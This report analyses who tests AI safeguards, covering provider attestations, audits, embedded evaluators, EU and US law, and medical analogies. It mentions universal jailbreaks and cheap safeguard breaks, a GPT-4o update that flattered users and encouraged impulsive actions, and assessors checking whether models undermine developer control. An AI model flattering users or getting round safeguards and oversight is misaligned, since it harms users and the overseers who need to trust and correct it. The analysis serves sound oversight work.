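| Changes that void it | A new model version, a change to either filter, or fine-tuning |

From this, the pharmacy could estimate that 1,000 similar customer questions a month in English would lead to about two dangerous answers, and decide whether that was tolerable. Its own test of 200 dangerous questions in English could not have given it so precise an estimate.

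The gaps are just as useful, because the pharmacy can use them to decide where to spend its own testing budget. Its chatbot will draw on medicine leaflets and answer in three languages, so the 0.2% is only a starting point. Listing the gaps is also a simple way to give deployers the kind of warning that CDT asked for.

An attestation that covers only one model version can quickly become outdated. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. A deployer that adopted each new model would have needed three attestations in just over four months.

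### What providers have committed to

Many large providers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the framework met it to the highest possible standard. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

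The companies did especially poorly on safeguards. None scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Stelling and colleagues found third-party verification of safeguards against misuse "almost fully absent". Only OpenAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, described any external process for it, and both reserved the right to decide whether to use it. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

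These scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they commit to. OpenAI's framework left outside testing of safeguards optional, but the company arranged a good deal of it for GPT-5.6. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scoring also involved judgment, and the researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores do not reflect the new version of Anthropic's framework, issued in February 2026.

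The strongest argument for relying on providers is that some test more, and report more candidly, than their frameworks require. OpenAI disclosed in its system card that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI says that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the aim is to make finding them slow and costly.

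Providers differ in how well they achieve that. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held, while FAR.AI broke those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not necessarily conflict with the institute's, because the institute could see the monitor's reasoning and began testing before OpenAI had finished its fixes. But a deployer cannot assume that one large provider's safeguards are as strong as another's.

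Providers also have a reply to the complaint about missing thresholds. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards because measuring their resilience to new attacks is still an active area of research. That is a good reason not to guarantee a failure rate against new attacks, but a weaker reason not to set a pass mark on a defined set of tests, since OpenAI already publishes its scores on such sets.

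### The sycophancy update of April 2025

A provider can also miss a serious fault that its tests do not cover. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published its account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

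The formal tests had generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, had said that this one's behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not identified this as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI discourages it in its published rules for its models and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched.

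The company now calls this "the wrong call". It believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, and quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

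The episode counts against relying on a provider's test results alone, because OpenAI had every advantage in access and money and still overruled the people who had noticed something wrong. But it also shows that a provider can repair a model for everyone after release, which no deployer could have done. By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI had seen from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

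OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. Its promise to announce even subtle updates may matter as much to deployers. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Without notice, a deployer would not know that it had to repeat its own tests or that an attestation no longer applied.

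## The case for independent verification

Providers sell access to their models, so they gain when customers believe that the safeguards work. Deployers see only the model's replies and cannot check most of what a provider tells them. Supporters of independent verification conclude that a body that neither supplies nor deploys the system should check the provider's claims, and that this body needs information the provider does not publish.

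*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and judge those companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. It rejects the simplest alternative, having providers publish everything for anyone to check, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A full description of a filter, for example, would help customers judge it but would also help attackers get around it. Companies in other industries show confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms, and the paper proposes the same arrangement for these AI companies.

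The case for independent verification holds even when providers are honest. The OpenAI staff who launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did not plan to deceive anyone, but they trusted good test results over their own testers' doubts. Outside assessors have no launch date to meet or earlier decision to defend, and OpenAI says they provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

There is less direct evidence that AI companies overstate their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on the poor record of self-assessment in other industries. Several of them also work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became common.

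### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from reading a provider's documents to searching its servers, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while at the higher levels the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organization.

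Suppose a provider claims that its filter screens every reply from the Lagos pharmacy chain's chatbot. The last two columns of this table apply the levels to that invented case:

| Level | General description | What the auditor might examine | What the auditor would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice in AI | The filter, on a system that the provider sets up for the test, and selected documents | That customers get the same filter and that the documents are complete |
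| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of company-wide risks | Also the settings for real customers, records of changes, and interviews with the engineers who can switch the filter off | That the records are genuine and the engineers candid |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Also whether the records match what the servers actually run | That the provider has not gone to great lengths to mislead |
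| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Also whether the provider could run a stricter filter whenever the auditor is watching | Nothing that could change the conclusion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organizationally feasible. One difficulty is that to rule out deception, an auditor has to establish that the provider has left out nothing important, as well as that its records are accurate. Another is that the auditor would need the information that companies guard most closely. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read such material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize what the company cannot share directly, though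 the auditor would then have to trust the summary. They want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research on these problems, and the leading companies to try out the higher levels early.

For now, a deployer that relies on an audit still relies partly on the provider's word. An audit can also go out of date as quickly as an attestation. Brundage and colleagues say this can happen within days or weeks in some respects, and they want each finding to expire when the conditions it rests on change.

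### Confirming a provider's tests or running new ones

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of work that outside assessors can do for a provider. In confirmation, they check tests the provider has already run. In robustness assessment, they devise different tests. In supplementation, they lend the provider expertise or staff that it lacks.

Confirmation takes three forms. In replication, the assessor reruns the provider's tests, usually focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. These forms catch different faults. For example, replication can reveal a mistake in the scoring software that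 a methodology review would miss because nobody reruns the tests.

OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of a set of difficult biology conversations. An assessor could rerun the same conversations, ask whether they resemble what real attackers write, and consider whether 94.8% is high enough to justify a release. Confirming the result in these ways would help a customer decide whether to believe it, but would not uncover a kind of attack that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. To find one, the assessor would have to write new conversations or try its own methods of defeating the monitor.

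The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, thinks confirmation may be enough for models far from any dangerous level of ability, and suggests adding robustness assessments as models approach one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria in any audit. Their position is stronger for deployers, because an assessor limited to the provider's tests will miss whatever those tests don't cover. If the provider never tested its model in Yoruba, the pharmacy chain will learn nothing about how the model behaves in Yoruba from even a perfect replication of the provider's tests.

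Confirmation also requires a claim specific enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, which has no settled methods of measurement. It is easier to make such claims about everyday safeguards. For example, an auditor could rerun the medical questions in the pharmacy's hypothetical attestation, but few providers give deployers anything so specific.

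### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late for some risks, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before the public can use it. The danger also often depends on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work on their premises.

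Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

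Anthropic had broader powers over an assessment METR published in November of how much AI is speeding up research at the company, and could remove any non-public information from it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and that some evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

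That trust is worth something if the assessor is willing to disagree with the company it assesses. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it published that opinion.

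On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a program with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

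*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

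Apollo Research has similar terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters because employees are often the best source on whether staff routinely switch off a safeguard that exists on paper. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

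OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable when the finding is a working attack, but it leaves deployers whose products are already on sale unaware of a weakness the assessor has found.

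Both programs concentrate on the largest risks from the most advanced models. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, not in customers' products. A toy company would learn something from them about how carefully OpenAI works, but little about whether a toy bear built on an OpenAI model will start talking about sex.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An assessor that depends on a company for access, staff approval or money has a reason to be lenient. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standards for what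 embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up capacity for embedded evaluation.

The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from pollution control in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year field experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. The economists randomly selected 233 of 473 such plants for a different system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second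 year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The economists took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, probably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

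The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the central fee or the repeat visits helped most. Its setting also differs from AI. Smokestack emissions have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second team can readily catch a false reading. A second team could also catch a false result on a fixed set of medical questions, but it would find it much harder to prove that an assessor had been lenient in judging a provider's safety culture. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence that auditors whom companies choose and pay can mislead the public on a large scale, but weaker evidence that the same reforms would work for AI.

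None of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI has all the features of the Gujarat reform. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But OpenAI chose which organizations to invite and approves the individuals. Nobody assigns assessors at random or sends a second team to repeat their work.

Auditors can also have social ties to developers, as well as financial ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent of it, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's disagreement with Anthropic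 over the early-warning threshold counts against the harshest version of Gyges's charge, but Anthropic will still be able to revoke METR's authority until a law or a regulator guarantees an auditor's access.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, the change that the Gujarat experiment most directly supports.

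### The cost of checking every deployment

Even an honest and well-informed audit of a provider doesn't cover deployments, which add their own instructions, documents and fine-tuning. An auditor at OpenAI could have confirmed every figure in a model's system card without learning that FoloToy had put the model in a teddy bear, or that parents could switch the bear to another company's model.

Auditing every deployment as thoroughly as auditors examine a provider would take far too much work. If three people spent six weeks on each, 10,000 deployments would take 180,000 weeks of work, or about 4,000 people working for a year. There are already too few qualified auditors even for the handful of leading providers, and a few laws have begun to require audits of those providers.

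An outside body could check far fewer deployments and still give the other deployers a reason to report honestly. It might let deployers run their own tests and then repeat a random sample of them, as the second team did in Gujarat. If each repeat also took three people six weeks, repeating 200 out of 10,000 would take about 80 people working for a year. Regulators could concentrate on risky uses, and an outside test can be much simpler than a full audit. PIRG needed only a $99 bear and time to test it, and outside laboratories already make limited independent checks of hospitals' radiotherapy machines.

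Ready-made methods would further lower the cost of each check. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers call it assurance, a term they borrow from accounting. By their definition, an audit mainly examines a system's results, usually after launch, to find what is wrong with it. Assurance also covers how people designed, built and deployed the system, can begin at any stage, and is meant to improve it.

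The assessor starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews each group, including managers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects, using a set of questions for each. Next, the assessor rates the process and the results against a table of good practices, using the interviews and evidence such as data and test results. Finally, the assessor uses a report template to set out the findings and recommend improvements. For the pharmacy chain's chatbot, the assessor might ask who updates the medicine leaflets, whether a Yoruba speaker has checked the answers, and who would notice if the provider changed the model.

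This partly answers the objection about cost, because the assessor does not have to invent a new method for each deployment. Kim and colleagues note that many organizations lack the means to design their own. Deployers could also ask themselves the same questions before an outside assessment and fix the obvious faults while repairs are still easy.

The researchers tried their method on two working tools, one that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The method revealed specific problems in both. The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who were broadly favorable about the method's soundness and usefulness.

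Two cases show that people can use the method in quite different organizations, but they are very little evidence of how many faults it misses. An assessor who missed the most serious fault in one deployment out of three would still have a 44% chance of finding it in both trials. The researchers also applied the method themselves, and an assessor who knew it less well might do worse. They don't claim that a better process causes better results, and they call for larger and longer studies. Neither tool holds open-ended conversations with the public, so the trials are even weaker evidence for a product like Kumma.

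## What law and contracts require of each party

As of December 2026, AI-specific rules require a company or agency to test a finished AI product in only a few situations. The European Union has postponed its testing duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. US federal agencies already have to test AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety, but American bank regulators exclude generative AI from their guidance on testing models. State laws on the largest developers deal with catastrophes rather than everyday products.

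### Testing duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines the roles differently from everyday usage. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. FoloToy would therefore probably count as the provider of Kumma's AI system, even though it bought the model from OpenAI. The Act has separate rules for whoever makes the underlying general-purpose model. An employer that buys a finished program for screening job applications is a deployer.

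The strictest testing duties concern high-risk systems. They include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and migration control, and AI systems in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Under *Article 9* in the European Commission's text, the provider must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, how much deployers are likely to know, and possible harm to people under 18.

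This is close to requiring a structured test suite with a pass mark, but the Act gives no figures. The provider of a screening program could set the pass mark at 90% or 99%, and the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most Annex III uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements) without an outside body. Biometric systems are the main exception.

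European standards bodies are late in supplying the missing detail. This is partly why *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, changed the timetable. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028, for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An employer that buys a screening program today therefore cannot assume that anyone has tested it to the Act's standard.

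Kumma may not be subject to any of these duties. Annex III does not list talking toys, and AI in a product counts as high-risk under Annex I only if the product must be assessed by an outside body and meets other conditions.

### What deployers must do under Article 26

*Article 26* in the European Commission's text requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The deployer has no general duty to test the system before use. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These duties start on the same dates as the provider's.

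If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. But it only has to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. For example, a screening program might give lower scores to applicants who write in a second language. An employer might discover this by running a few hundred old applications through the program before buying it. An employer that skips this test could follow the instructions carefully for years without noticing the problem if they don't mention it.

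### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties, including testing, if it makes one of three changes listed in *Article 25* in the European Commission's text:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, which may be a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

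The last of these is probably the easiest to do by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal analysis, gives the example of an organization that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. A personnel department could do this in an afternoon with a general-purpose chatbot and a page of instructions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so having a recruiter read every recommendation would not change the classification.

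What counts as a substantial modification is less clear. The Act defines it as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Fine-tuning a screening program on a company's past hiring decisions might qualify. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

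A company that becomes a provider in this way gains some rights as well as duties. The original provider must give it technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and offer "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The 2026 regulation added these details, along with fines for providers that do not cooperate. Such access could let the company examine more than the system's replies.

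But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose chatbots therefore have a reason to put such a sentence in their terms, though it may not protect them completely. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status for its own system merely by asserting that it excludes high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the supplier will give. The Act does not specify how a small company should get a large model maker to sign a useful agreement.

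Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this problem with the compliance and development teams of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds such a system is responsible for its final compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to prove that the system complies. For example, it could test whether changing the name on a CV changes the score, but it would have to ask the model's maker what data the model was trained on.

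### EU duties already in force

Two EU testing rules do apply in December 2026. Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable and widely used ones, have had to evaluate their models. According to *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. Providers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. These tests concern the model and EU-wide dangers, so they need not cover any deployer's instructions, documents or filters.

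The other rule took effect on December 2, 2026, and deals directly with safeguards. It bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Its examples include refusal training, content filters and abuse detection.

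A company that builds a photo-editing app on someone else's image model is the app's provider, so it needs evidence that the safeguards work in the app itself. The model maker's test results may not be enough. A hairdresser who uses the app to show customers new hairstyles is a deployer and has no such duty. Even if a system's safeguards are inadequate, a deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

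Testing whether an app can generate child sexual abuse material is legally dangerous, because producing such material is normally a crime. The regulation allows legitimate red teaming only where national law provides a defense. A company should get legal advice before testing its app for this.

### US federal agencies

The clearest duty on a deployer to test AI it cannot inspect is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to document that they met the memorandum's minimum requirements, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet them. The memorandum was still on the White House list in July 2026, and no later title there suggested a replacement.

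Before using high-impact AI, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world. If it has no access to the source code, model or data, it must test in another way. It can query the service and examine the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

The first method is better for checking safeguards. An agency that queries the service itself sees every reply and can keep its questions secret. If it hands the questions over, it has to trust the vendor to run them on the right version and report all the results. The vendor could also train its model on the questions, which would improve the score without making the system any better in use. The memorandum's advice on buying AI tells agencies to make sure that vendors do not train on the test data.

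An agency also has to write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Testing and human review continue after launch, where feasible, and have to be able to detect changes to the system. But OMB does not set a minimum number of tests or a maximum failure rate, so an agency could meet the testing requirement with 50 questions or 50,000.

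The requirements do not apply to the intelligence agencies or to small, short pilot projects that an agency's chief AI officer has approved. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

The definition of high-impact AI may matter more than these exceptions. The memorandum presumes that AI used as a principal basis for hiring decisions is high-impact. In August 2026, however, the government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that needs stricter risk management (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). An agency might therefore leave a screening tool untested because its staff make the final decision. The EU would treat a similar tool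 as high-risk regardless of who makes that decision.

Federal contracts for language models must also require compliance with the government's "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. The rule expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

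### Banks

American bank regulators have long expected banks to check the models they buy. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and other regulators jointly replaced their older guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It describes validating vendor products as an important part of managing risk, even when the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret. The bank's own staff or an outside party can do the validation, generally before the bank first uses the model.

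The validators should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance. Afterwards the bank should keep comparing the model's output with what happens. For example, if a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default, it can check the predictions a year later against the loans that went unpaid. A bank that has adapted the model to its own business should document, justify and evaluate the changes. This requirement is very close to the case for testing by the deployer, because it makes the buyer responsible for its own configuration.

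The guidance is also flexible about independence. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are objective, competent and influential enough to get the model changed. But it says that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk management. A bank therefore does not necessarily need a separate validation department, and having one does not guarantee a good test.

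The guidance does not cover chatbots built on large language models. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must decide for itself how to control them. It could therefore spend months validating its loan-default model but only an afternoon on ad hoc checks before releasing a chatbot that explains its loans, without departing from the guidance.

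The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank simply for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

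### Large developers

Several American rules apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they do not have to use any.

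New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. They are due to hire the auditors by December 31, a month before the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, so the first auditors may start without an agreed standard to audit against.

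| Rule | Main duties | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | None required, but developers disclose any they use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No independent audit required | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
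| White House accord | Internal safety teams | Outside auditors | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

None of the four requires anyone to test a deployer's own configuration. Companies like FoloToy are far too small to be covered, and a toy bear that talks to a child about sex does not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

### What providers' terms require

Where the law doesn't address testing, the contract usually leaves the deployer responsible for testing its own product. Meta tells developers in the model card for Llama 4, an open model released in April 2025, to do safety testing and tuning for their application before deploying it. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms make customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit their use and whether a person should review them first.

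The same companies restrict how a deployer may test. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibits deliberately bypassing its safeguards to obtain harmful output, for example by jailbreaking, without the company's prior authorization. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 forbids users from intentionally circumventing the model's safety measures. A deployer that attacks its own product as a test could therefore break its contract. The rules have a sensible purpose, since a provider watching its traffic cannot easily tell a tester from an attacker.

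Testing with plain questions carries less risk than testing with attacks. A pharmacy that asks its chatbot how many painkillers are dangerous is not bypassing any safeguard, though a long run of such questions might set off the provider's monitoring. If the pharmacy also wants to hire a red team, the provider's written permission should state which accounts, dates and subjects the tests will cover.

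## How medicine divides testing between makers and users

Medicine has long required users of medical tests and equipment to check products they did not design. Here, "maker" means the company that supplies a test, machine or program, because "provider" in health care usually means a doctor or hospital. Laboratories have the most settled division of work between makers and users, and radiotherapy has the best evidence on how many faults users' checks catch.

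### Medical laboratories

A US laboratory that introduces a blood test cleared or approved by the FDA must check the test before reporting any patient's result, but it does not have to repeat all the maker's work. Under a federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1253, the laboratory must show that it can achieve accuracy, precision and range comparable to the maker's figures, and check that the maker's normal values suit its own patients. The simplest tests are exempt from these requirements. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, oversees the laboratories.

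CMS's brochure for laboratories, *Verification of Performance Specifications*, explains each step. Suppose a laboratory buys a machine that measures cholesterol. To check its accuracy, staff run samples with known values and see whether the results fall within the maker's stated limits. To check its precision, several of them run the same samples on different days. They also test samples at the highest and lowest levels that the maker says the machine can measure, because the laboratory may report only results within the range it has verified. Finally, they consider whether the maker's normal range fits their patients, since a range based on middle-aged adults might not suit a children's hospital.

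A second machine of the same model needs its own verification. The maker may supply a procedure and samples, but the laboratory must do the verification and its director must approve the procedure. CMS leaves the number of samples to the director and the technical supervisor.

A laboratory that modifies the test must establish the test's performance itself, including the smallest amount of a substance it can detect and which other substances interfere with the result. By the same logic, a company that fine-tunes an AI model would have to measure the model's failure rate again.

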